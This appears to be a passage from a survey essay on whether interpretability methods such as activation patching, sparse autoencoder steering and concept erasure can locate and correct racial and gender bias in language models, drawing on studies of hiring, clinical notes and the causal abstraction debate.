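The model exaggerates real differences. If 76 percent of the multiple sclerosis patients it described were women, it would match the facts, but its KL divergence from an even split would still be about 0.2. An engineer who kept editing until the divergence reached zero would remove medical knowledge. Engineers therefore need a reference distribution for each use of the model, and interpretability research can't supply one.

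### When a model treats "black" as a colour

A model may also need to represent race to avoid racial bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B, trained only to predict text, with the aligned version, trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Explicit prompts had the model rate how far it agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver". Implicit prompts, adapted from a psychological test, had it pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

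Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6 to 8.13 percent of answers. But implicit bias, measured as the share of pairings that linked "black" with guilt, weapons or something unpleasant, rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. Random pairing would give 50 percent.

Two variations suggest this was because the aligned model took "black" as a colour unless something in the prompt pointed to race. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, implicit bias was 93.6 percent, almost the same as before. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it was only 38.5 percent.

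They checked this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activation for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and copied it into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or to colour. Their race-blind score is

(change in the probability of "color") − (change in the probability of "race")

If the copied activation raised the probability of "color" by 0.10 and lowered that of "race" by 0.05, the score would be 0.15. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt was explicitly about colours. The base model scored −0.022, so it favoured neither meaning. With names, the aligned model scored −0.345, which shows that it could still represent race.

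Sun and colleagues propose that alignment training made the model cautious about race, but that this caution isn't triggered when the model represents "black" as a colour. They tested this by making the 8B model represent race more strongly. Copying in activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced implicit bias from 97.3 to 71.2 percent, and worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the two words as racial terms reduced it to 42.4 percent. Fine-tuning only the early layers did just as well, and also reduced explicit bias from 61.1 to 11.5 percent. However, the share of responses without a clear answer rose from 0.7 percent before fine-tuning to 3.7 percent when they fine-tuned the early layers and 16.8 percent when they fine-tuned all layers.

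Copying activations had a smaller effect than fine-tuning, but it tests the explanation better. Many of the fine-tuning examples discussed racial disparities, so the model may have learned to talk carefully about discrimination as well as to read "black" as a race.

The original result may also not be racial bias at all. If the model represents "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect the colour's associations in English, as in "blackmail" and "black mark", rather than anything about Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is defensible for a product people will use, but the result with names is a reason to doubt that alignment made the model more prejudiced against people.

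The experiment raises a difficulty for concept erasure and for résumé edits like Karvonen and Marks's. If a model's caution about race depends on representing race, erasing that representation might also remove the caution. Karvonen and Marks found no sign of this in interview decisions, where their edit reduced the gaps. But a model that can't tell candidates' groups apart has little basis for a biased interview decision, whereas a word like "black" keeps its other associations even after race is erased.

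### Whether a bias stays in one place

Any plan to remove a stereotype and leave the rest intact depends on the stereotype having a location in the model, and on that location not changing before the edit. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) tested this on two sizes of GPT-2 and on Llama-2, using prompts such as "Afghan people are so" for nationality and sentences about people in various professions for gender.

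They examined edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, and estimated each edge's indirect effect on the bias, as Vig and colleagues had done for neurons. The substituted values came from altered prompts such as "Abc people are so". Edges with large estimated effects were concentrated in a few layers, for example layers 2 to 6 in small GPT-2.

But the list of edges changed easily. The edges for nationality and gender hardly overlapped, so finding one bias helped little in finding the other. Adding "As expected," to the start of a nationality prompt barely alters its meaning, but it produced a largely different set of edges. Fine-tuning the models on Shakespeare did too, even though it left the bias unchanged. An engineer who had located a bias would have to search for it again after any update to the model.

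Chandna and colleagues then fed altered values through the top edges and measured how much this damaged the models' ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical and to pick out names of people and places. In small GPT-2, one of the nationality biases fell by 36 percent, while grammar scores fell by 23 percent and name recognition by 20 percent. They conclude that the edges responsible for bias also serve other tasks. But their results vary a good deal by model and prompt. In Llama-2, the bias on the "As expected" prompts fell by 35 percent and the other two scores changed by only a hundredth of a percent. In large GPT-2, the same edit reduced bias by 71 percent on one kind of prompt and increased it by 9 percent on the other.

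*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same method to a more general bias, the tendency to continue a sentence about "us" more favourably than one about "them". It used 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", built from 165 identities, and measured the probability of positive words minus the probability of negative ones. All four models tested (both sizes of GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B) wrote more positive continuations about the in-group.

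A short list of edges doesn't reproduce this bias well, although Prama and colleagues describe it as sparse. When they kept only the 30 highest-scoring edges in Llama-3, the measure for in-group prompts moved by 0.150 from its original value of 0.233. In large GPT-2 it moved by 0.214 from 0.250, leaving little of the original signal. They found the important edges of small GPT-2 mostly around layers 8 and 9, well after the layers that Chandna and colleagues had identified for nationality and gender in the earlier study. The two studies examined different biases, but together their findings count against a general bias component.

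After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, small GPT-2 kept 92 percent of its top in-group edges, Llama-3 kept about half, and Llama-2 kept 2 percent.

Prama and colleagues also replaced the values on the top 1 percent of edges and compared the effect with that of replacing the same number of randomly chosen active edges. The table shows the percentage fall in the bias score and in the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a description of an everyday event.

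| Model | Fall in bias, top edges | Fall in bias, random edges | Fall in HellaSwag, top edges | Fall in HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 6 | 24 | 29 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26 | 6 | 64 | 66 |
| Llama-3 8B | 36 | 10 | 54 | 50 |

The top edges are more closely tied to the bias than random ones. Prama and colleagues also conclude that these edges are entangled with general language ability, but the last two columns don't support that very well, because editing random edges did about as much damage. The method seems to break the model whichever edges it is applied to. After the edit, all four models were far worse at predicting ordinary text, and a lower bias score means little in a model that can barely produce sentences. A gentler edit would be a fairer test of entanglement, and Prama and colleagues recommend trying one.

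### Race and gender in medical records

Clinical tasks are a demanding test because race and gender are sometimes relevant. Ahsan and colleagues first looked for where OLMo-7B represents a patient's gender. They copied the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" into prompts asking the model to describe a patient with a disease it associates with women. Copying the activation into one middle layer and doubling its size made every patient the model described male, while the rest of the description stayed much the same.

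The same representation seems to be used for both medical facts and stereotypes. Ahsan and colleagues took an activation from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer and copied it into sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". The model had continued all 26 test sentences with a female pronoun, and the copied activation changed 25 of them to male. This resembles the case in which a name and a stereotype both act through g. It doesn't prove that the model normally handles the two in the same way, since a strong enough activation might override whatever the model normally uses. But an engineer who erased this information to correct the pronouns would have good reason to check what the model then wrote about prostate cancer.

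Race was more spread out than gender, appearing in both early and middle layers. Changing a single layer altered the patient's race much less reliably than it had altered gender, but changing several neighbouring layers together worked better.

Ahsan and colleagues also used these activations to assign a gender or race to real hospital notes about patients with anxiety, then asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for White patients, although the race figure varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Whether this is bias depends on what the doctor is asking. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so gender could reasonably inform a guess about a stranger. It is less clear that gender should change the answer when the model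 has a detailed account of the patient's hospital stay.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, want models that work with patient notes to use race only where it is relevant. They don't aim for equal rates of each diagnosis across groups, since a model that met that standard might ignore clinical facts that go with race. They tested whether sparse autoencoder features could keep two Gemma-2 models from using race where it is irrelevant.

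Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in each model that was strongly active for Black patients. It responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When they strengthened this feature, the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 80 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Strengthening a feature for White patients had little effect. The models' written reasons never mentioned race, so a doctor reading them would have missed the association that the feature revealed.

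Removing the feature worked well in a simple task. When asked to invent patients who abused cocaine, the smaller model made 88 percent of them Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered the share to 64 percent, and removing the feature lowered it to 46 percent. Removing the feature also did better than the instruction for high blood pressure in pregnancy and for uterine fibroids.

The advantage disappeared in more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the model hospital notes, stated the patient's race as Black or White, and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. In separate scenarios, they asked whether a patient should receive pain medication. They measured the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no", which are the scores it converts into probabilities. For fibroids, stating that the patient was Black rather than White raised this difference by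 0.51 on average, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of a "yes" to about 62 percent.

Removing every feature identified as related to race, seven in one model and nine in the other, reduced the fibroid gap by only 0.05. It reduced the gap for high blood pressure in pregnancy by 0.03, from 0.18, and had no effect on the other three tests. Editing five layers at once was no better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests, although for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer yes for White patients. In the main hiring results, by contrast, internal edits were more dependable than instructions. This difference may be due to the method as much as the task, since the clinical edit removed a handful of features in one layer, while Karvonen and Marks changed every layer.

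Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is mixed up with medical concepts in long clinical notes. A feature that responds to cocaine use may encode a medical fact about the patient, a guess about the patient's race, or both. Removing it could hide a drug problem that the doctor needs to know about, but keeping it could leave the guess about race in the model. A person inspecting such a feature, as in SHIFT, still can't tell whether to remove it.

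## Whether knowing what a component represents predicts what changing it does

Ahsan and Wallace found features that were active for Black patients, but removing them barely changed the model's answers about patients in hospital notes. To correct a model by understanding it, researchers have to go from knowing that a component represents race to predicting that changing it will change how the model treats race, and little else. They can test that prediction by making the change.

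### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers at Anthropic had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the first large test of whether engineers could adjust social bias in the same way. The researchers chose 29 features out of millions, with labels such as "gender bias awareness" and "multiple perspectives". They steered each one in turn and tested the model on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias. A typical question describes two people, such as an old man and a young man, and asks which one is forgetful, though the text doesn't say. A model that keeps choosing the old man gets a higher bias score.

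The researchers varied the strength of steering from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, the model's scores on general knowledge and medical questions stayed fairly close to normal between −5 and 5. Accuracy dropped sharply outside that range, so they measured bias only within it.

Some features did roughly what their labels suggest. Turning "multiple perspectives" up to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent, age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent, without making the answers less accurate. A "neutrality" feature lowered bias in all nine categories and slightly reduced accuracy. But moving "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. Someone who read only the label would probably have expected gender bias to fall, and would have had no reason to expect a larger effect on age bias.

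Political features had similar side effects. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion made the model choose anti-immigration answers 21.6 percentage points more often. Turning up a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers changed that rate by only 3.9 points.

An example in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024), by Durmus and colleagues, suggests how steering with a feature for "awareness" of gender bias could increase that bias. The researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At steering strength 5, it gave one ending, with "she", and explained that most nurses have historically been women, although many are men. At strength 12, it talked about elementary school teachers instead. The feature made gender more prominent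 in the answer, which a bias benchmark may count as bias.

Anthropic's researchers traced the problem to how they had identified the features. They had labelled each feature by the texts that activate it, without measuring how changing the feature affects the output. The labels also don't show which way a feature would push the model. A sexist paragraph and a criticism of sexism are both about gender bias, so changing a feature that activates on both could make the output more or less biased.

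### Choosing components by their effects

Researchers had already run into a similar puzzle with facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether finding where a model stores a fact tells an engineer where to edit it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew. Their method of finding a fact has three steps, shown here with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

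1. Run the model normally. In this example it gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3 percent.
2. Add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1 percent.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers presumably carry the fact.

They then edited the weights of one layer at a time so that the model would give a false answer. Edits did not work better at layers where the fact seemed to be stored. At the layer that one popular editing method uses by default, the correlation between how strongly the fact seemed to be stored there and how well the edit worked was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding where each fact seemed to be stored raised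 this to 94.8 percent.

One possible reason is that an edit can override a fact anywhere between where the model retrieves it and where it produces the answer. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble their method of locating facts, where the method located a fact was more closely related to where editing succeeded, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

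Since then, researchers have increasingly chosen components by their effect on the output, as SHIFT did in 2024. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) applied the idea to steering by giving each sparse autoencoder feature two scores. Both use the 20 words that the feature's direction most promotes, calculated from the model's weights. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are among these 20. For the output score, they strengthen the feature while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how likely the 20 words become.

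Arad and colleagues found that the same feature rarely has both a high input score and a high output score, so the texts that activate a feature are often a poor guide to whether it is useful for steering. For example, one feature in an early layer activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Strengthening it had no useful effect at moderate settings, and at a high setting the model repeated "school" over and over. A feature in a later layer promotes words like "hair" and has an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

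Features that are easy to interpret might still steer better on average. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 sparse autoencoders trained on three language models. They rated each autoencoder's interpretability by how well a language model could predict, from a written description of a feature, which texts would activate it. They also rated how well its features steered, then compared the autoencoders two at a time:

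τ = (pairs where the two ratings agree − pairs where they disagree) / all pairs

The rank correlation between an autoencoder's interpretability and how well it worked for steering was about 0.30. If there are no ties, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation disappeared when the analysis was limited to the features that most changed the model's predictions.

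### When the label is wrong

A label can also misdescribe what activates a feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated Anthropic's basic experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with labels generated by another language model. Steering worked in simple cases, such as when strengthening a coffee feature changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

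But another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responds to the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The edit's effect matched what activates the feature, and only the label was wrong. A better label would solve that problem, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a feature whose effects differ from what activates it.

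The effects also depended on steering strength in ways a feature's label would not predict. With the prompt "My favorite sport is", a tennis feature changed the answer from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model mention coffee at strength 5 and tea at strength 6, and at strength 8 the grammar began to break down.

Ronge and colleagues also question Anthropic's usable range. A model may keep its normal accuracy because the steered feature does very little, so normal accuracy alone doesn't show that a feature is useful. This can't be true of all 29 features, since steering the one for opposition to abortion changed answers on that topic by 50 percentage points within the range.

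These are selected examples, so they don't show how often labels fail. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results with labels supplied by people. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users put on posts in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. If a feature was active in posts tagged "baseball" but rarely in others, they labelled it "baseball". Strengthening the matched features introduced the labelled topic into the model's output almost as well as asking for it in a prompt. They also checked each feature's effect on the output, but leaving out this check made only a modest difference.

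So an accurate label can sometimes predict an effect. However, the researchers kept only the 50 best matches in each set of results. A topic like baseball is also an easy case, because it is clear what more baseball would look like in an answer, whereas more "gender bias awareness" could mean more bias or less.

### Side effects on other behaviour

An edit that changes the intended behaviour may still change others. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this for five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Using 17 datasets, they steered towards one goal at a time, such as less bias, and recorded what happened on all the tests unrelated to that goal:

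entanglement = √[ average over the other tests of (score after − score before)² ]

For example, if scores on three other tests change by +3, −4 and 0 points, the average change is close to zero, but the entanglement is √(25/3), or about 2.9. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out.

Steering against bias improved the targeted scores by less than 20 percent, perhaps because the models already did well. It also unpredictably changed how often Gemma and Qwen made things up. In one setting, steering that improved Qwen's answers on the BBQ bias benchmark sometimes worsened its results on a test of whether it agrees with toxic statements about social groups. Reasoning scores hardly changed, so an engineer who checks only general ability, for instance with MMLU, could miss these side effects.

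In all three models, deleting the direction between two group averages reduced bias by more than five times the typical side effect. Affine concept editing, the method used for the hiring edit, reduced bias by about two to four times the side effect. But another common method increased bias in two of the models, and no method was best in all three.

Raedler and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, found that further training can change what an edit does. Steering suppressed stereotypes, as intended, in models trained only to predict text, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. This difference did not show in overall scores. They hypothesise that fine-tuning leaves activations varying mostly along a few shared directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap. The problem isn't universal, since the models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments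 were fine-tuned and editing them still narrowed the gaps. But an engineer who finds a direction before fine-tuning has good reason to test it again afterwards.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

If engineers have to test every edit anyway, they might do as well with a method that ignores the model's internals, such as prompting. Durmus and colleagues compared steering with prompting on political questions. Claude chose anti-abortion answers 12.8 percent of the time when a prompt told it that it generally supports abortion rights, and 83.0 percent when the prompt said it generally opposes abortion. The same two prompts produced anti-immigration answers 16.3 and 51.5 percent of the time, although neither mentions immigration. The side effect was about half as large as the main effect when they changed the prompt, and a little over two fifths as large when they steered the feature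 for opposition to abortion.

Prompts could also have unpredictable effects. One saying that Claude was strongly against abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68.1 percent) than the milder version. Durmus and colleagues found that neither prompting nor feature steering was clearly better.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger comparison, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. They tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text and how well it could make the model include the concept in its answers. For the second task, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept (C), how well it followed the user's instruction (I) and its fluency (F). The overall score was

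3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and any rating of zero makes the overall score zero. In the table, a detection score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
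| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probe was nearly the best at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features made detection much better and steering slightly worse. These results are direct evidence that a direction can represent a concept very well and still be a poor way to change how the model uses it. Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction for both tasks, did better, scoring 0.543 on steering.

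Later researchers have defended autoencoders against these results. Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and reached 0.546 at one layer of the larger model, where LoRA had scored 0.602. They report a two- to threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' published score of 0.191 for the same layer. Part of that gain came from other differences in the experiment, because their own features scored 0.293 before they discarded any. Jørgensen and Hansen also came close to LoRA. Neither group matched prompting, which scored 1.075 at that layer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that choosing features only by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

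AxBench measures how well a method can add a concept, but debiasing usually means stopping a model from using one. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention baseball, but ignoring an applicant's name when instructed to may be much harder. Internal edits were more dependable than instructions in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests but less so in Ahsan and Wallace's clinical ones, so an engineer would have to try both on their own task.

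### How much understanding a correction uses

Karvonen and Marks's edit is among the best evidence that a model can be corrected by editing its internals, but like other forms of concept erasure, it required little knowledge of how the model works. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues computed the same kind of direction, a difference between two averages, from 144 labelled examples per concept. Besides the examples, an engineer needs only access to the activations and reason to hope that the concept lies along a single direction. SHIFT relied on more understanding, but it didn't require working out how the classifier combined the features into a decision.

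A full account of that kind has proved hard to produce. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates more on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because of the difficulty, but Lindsey also argues that safety work needs interpretability now, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards solving particular problems directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

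Those who think understanding a model helps correct it can reply that partial knowledge is often enough. An engineer can delete G from the scoring rule S = 2E + C + G without knowing why experience counts double. Similarly, Ronge and colleagues point out that regulators approve a drug without knowing how it affects every molecular pathway, as long as trials show what it does to patients. But they conclude that researchers should pay less attention to what a feature represents and more to what happens when someone changes it.

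The reply fits the corrections that have worked, but accepting it means giving up the hope that a correction will hold in situations nobody has tested. A drug trial mainly supports giving the drug to people like those in the trial. Engineers who trust an edit because it passed tests have to test it in conditions like those where they will use it, as they would with a prompt or a retrained model.

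Partial knowledge of what a component represents can still help researchers choose what to test. Karvonen and Marks, for instance, tested their edit on a cue to race that was not in the examples used to make the edit. Someone who knows that a feature fires on discussions of gender bias could check whether strengthening it makes the model bring up gender more often.

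## What is changed when a model's representation of race is edited

Nguyen and Tan call the part of Gemma they edited a "race subspace", and Karvonen and Marks describe their directions as directions for race and gender. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that no one could change a person's race or sex and leave the rest of the person the same. If they are right, it is unclear what the engineers changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann were writing about models of society and did not discuss edits to a network, and neither side has supplied the reasoning needed to apply their argument to such edits.

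### Two causal systems

When a language model screens a résumé, two causal systems affect the result. One is society, where race affects people's names, where they live and which colleges they attend. The other is the network, which turns the résumé into a yes or no.

Holland denied that race could be a cause because nobody can set a person's race. But an engineer can set any activation in a network to any value and let the rest of the computation run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares this to having unlimited freedom to record and alter the activity of a brain. Holland also required the same individual to appear with and without the treatment. A network can meet that requirement because it can process the same résumé twice, once with the activation changed. His objection therefore does not apply to an internal edit.

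The modularity objection is harder to dismiss, because being able to change one variable without changing the others doesn't show that one represents race and another represents experience. The objection does fail for single numbers, since overwriting one entry of an activation leaves the others at that layer unchanged, and for directions that span many entries. Geiger and colleagues point out that if we describe the activations with a new set of variables, we can always change one and keep the others as they were. But this is true however badly we choose the variables.

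The objection can return at that level. Suppose a model counts military experience in favor of applicants it infers are Black and against applicants it infers are White. Changing the inferred race would then also change how the model rates the experience. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that in society such interpretations are part of what race is. In a network, the rating might be computed several layers after the inference, and an engineer could then change the inference while holding the rating fixed, and measure the effect of each. If the model computed both at once along overlapping directions, it would be unclear how much of the change to call a change of race. The two hiring studies measured how edits affected decisions, so they don't settle which case is closer to what happens in the models.

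### Race as the model infers it

Nguyen and Tan looked for a variable they define as "an applicant's race inferred from their name". But they trained the subspace to reproduce the model's decision when the name changes, so it could pick up anything in a name that affects the decision, including class or sex. Three of their four lists of names balanced men's and women's names, so some swaps may have changed the applicant's apparent sex as well as race.

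Karvonen and Marks also used names to find their direction, but their edit reduced the gap between résumés that differed only in the college listed as well. That suggests the direction represents something more general than names. Even so, either edit can at most change the race the model infers, not the applicant's actual race or the effects it had before the résumé arrived.

This makes the edited variable similar to perceived race, which Greiner and Rubin proposed to study in place of race itself. Their proposal suits a network better than a hiring committee, because Greiner dates the treatment from the moment a decision-maker first perceives race, and researchers can look for that moment in a network. In Gemma's admissions decisions, swapping the subspace reproduced the effect of changing the name up to 66 percent of the time at the last token of the name, and up to 85 percent at the end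 of the prompt. Nguyen and Tan take this as a sign that the model derives information about race from the name. The 66 percent figure may be an underestimate, because names of different lengths did not line up in their comparisons.

Mossé and colleagues argue against the perception view that the modularity problem recurs when race is replaced with perceived race, because changing how an employer perceives someone's race will also change how the employer perceives the person's name and education. Similarly, changing the race a model infers may also change how it interprets the person's other attributes.

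### A shared tool with a shared weakness

Mossé and colleagues' account of discrimination and Nguyen and Tan's search both use causal abstraction. Each uses an alignment map to match a detailed model to a simpler one with a variable for race. The detailed model is of a person in the account of discrimination and of a network's activations in the search. The philosopher Thomas Icard co-wrote both the account and the paper that introduced distributed alignment search.

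Mossé and colleagues rely on causal consistency to rule out bad maps. It requires matching interventions to have matching effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this requirement can be far too easy to meet in networks. If the map can take any form, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it.

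The proof assumes that:

- one could in principle list all the possible inputs;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible answer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for most practical purposes, though they give cases where some of them fail.

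One can think of the map as a lookup table. If no layer loses information, each activation identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough map can then compute what the algorithm would answer for that input after some change, and move the activation to a point where the network gives that answer. The algorithm's variables then appear to be inside the network, although the map computed the answer.

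Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, recording whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They used another neural network to map between Pythia language models and the algorithm, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. This worked even when the models' weights were random and the models couldn't do the task.

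Linear maps gave more sensible results. For a model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and they came close to a perfect match only once training was complete. But their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, which suggests that a linear map can itself learn some of the task.

Nguyen and Tan's search allows only linear maps, so the proof doesn't cover it. However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can mislead as well. They consider a model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly, and ask whether a search could make it look as if the choice depended on the subject's gender. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing later uses it. The second determines the verb, which is singular if the entry is negative and plural if it is positive.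 Both subjects are singular:

man = (−1, −0.5) and woman = (1, −0.5)

If the search picks the diagonal direction, which mixes the two entries equally, then replacing the man's component along it with the woman's adds 1 to both entries. The result is (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. The model never uses gender to choose the verb's form, but the swap makes it seem that it does, because the map has combined a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

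The researchers found a feature of this kind in Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They found another in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Swapping that feature's values changed the answer by ten, as if the model had carried a one or failed to. But deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model can apparently add without them. The researchers caution that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

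A race subspace could be misleading in the same way. Nguyen and Tan found their best match at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, so their search might have combined a direction that separates names with one that pushes the answer towards yes or no. In Gemma, though, averaging the subspace reduced bias in admissions without making the model accept or reject everyone, which would be surprising if the bias depended entirely on other parts of the model. The same edit did not reduce LLaMA's bias in hiring.

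### Limits on the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 proof. In their view, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever a suitable map exists, because the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such match explains what the network does. A good explanation should also help predict how the network handles new inputs, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works probably won't. This is part of their case for linear maps. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's answers to altered versions of a task.

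Sutter and colleagues' 2025 results support the emphasis on new inputs. The researchers' learned map no longer worked well when the test sentences contained names absent from training. They conclude that researchers must choose the limits on a map case by case, and that linear maps are sensible where there is reason to think the model stores the information linearly.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and allows only linear maps that cannot enlarge the activations. This limit may exclude some misleading maps but not all, because *Parasite Features* includes a version of its proof, under stricter assumptions, for rotations, which don't enlarge activations.

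Geiger and colleagues don't discuss the hiring studies, but by their standard Karvonen and Marks's directions are better than Nguyen and Tan's subspace, because the directions worked better on new kinds of input. There is therefore less reason to think the subspace captures how Gemma represents race in general.

Mossé and colleagues propose a similar test for race in society. Whether race is a useful cause depends largely on whether grouping people by race explains outcomes across many settings. They leave open whether any plausible map would pass this test.

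### Choosing what to neutralise

Even with a reliable map, an engineer has to decide how many of the features correlated with race to neutralise. None of these papers uses the scoring rule S = 2E + C + G, but extending that example shows how this decision can go unnoticed.

Write an applicant's activation as (E, C, G), for experience, college and group. As before, everyone in group 1 attended the college and nobody in group 0 did. Let every applicant have three years of experience. To find a direction for group, the engineer needs examples from both groups, and could get them in two ways:

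- **Matched applications.** The engineer takes one application and changes only the group, as in an audit study. The averages differ only in G, so the midpoint edit sets G to 0.5 for everyone.
- **Typical applicants.** The engineer compares ordinary applicants from each group. The averages are (3, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1), so the direction includes college, and the edit sets both C and G to 0.5.

| Edit | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 | Gap |
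|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Direction from matched applications | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Direction from typical applicants | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The formula for the edit is the same in both cases. The engineer's choice of examples determines whether the edit treats college as part of group membership, which the engineer may not notice.

Closing the whole gap can make the score less informative. Suppose an applicant from group 0 manages to attend the college. Without an edit, she scores 7, one point more than the others in her group. After the edit based on typical applicants, everyone scores 7, so she gets no credit for college, even if she learned something useful there.

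An employer could investigate whether the college teaches anything useful by comparing how people perform in the job. Inspecting the network wouldn't help, because C adds one point whether or not the training is useful. Even if it is useful, group membership decided who received it. One employer might think it fair to reward a skill however the applicant acquired it, while another might think this passes on an earlier injustice. They could agree about every number in the network and still disagree about what to neutralise, so the choice is partly moral.

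Mossé and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about audit studies. They distinguish deciding what a social category consists of from deciding what to vary in a test. For example, a researcher might think norms of dress are part of gender but still compare a man and a woman who both wear skirts, to learn how employers treat men who don't conform to those norms. Similarly, an engineer could regard attending a historically Black college as part of race and still leave it in the score as a qualification.

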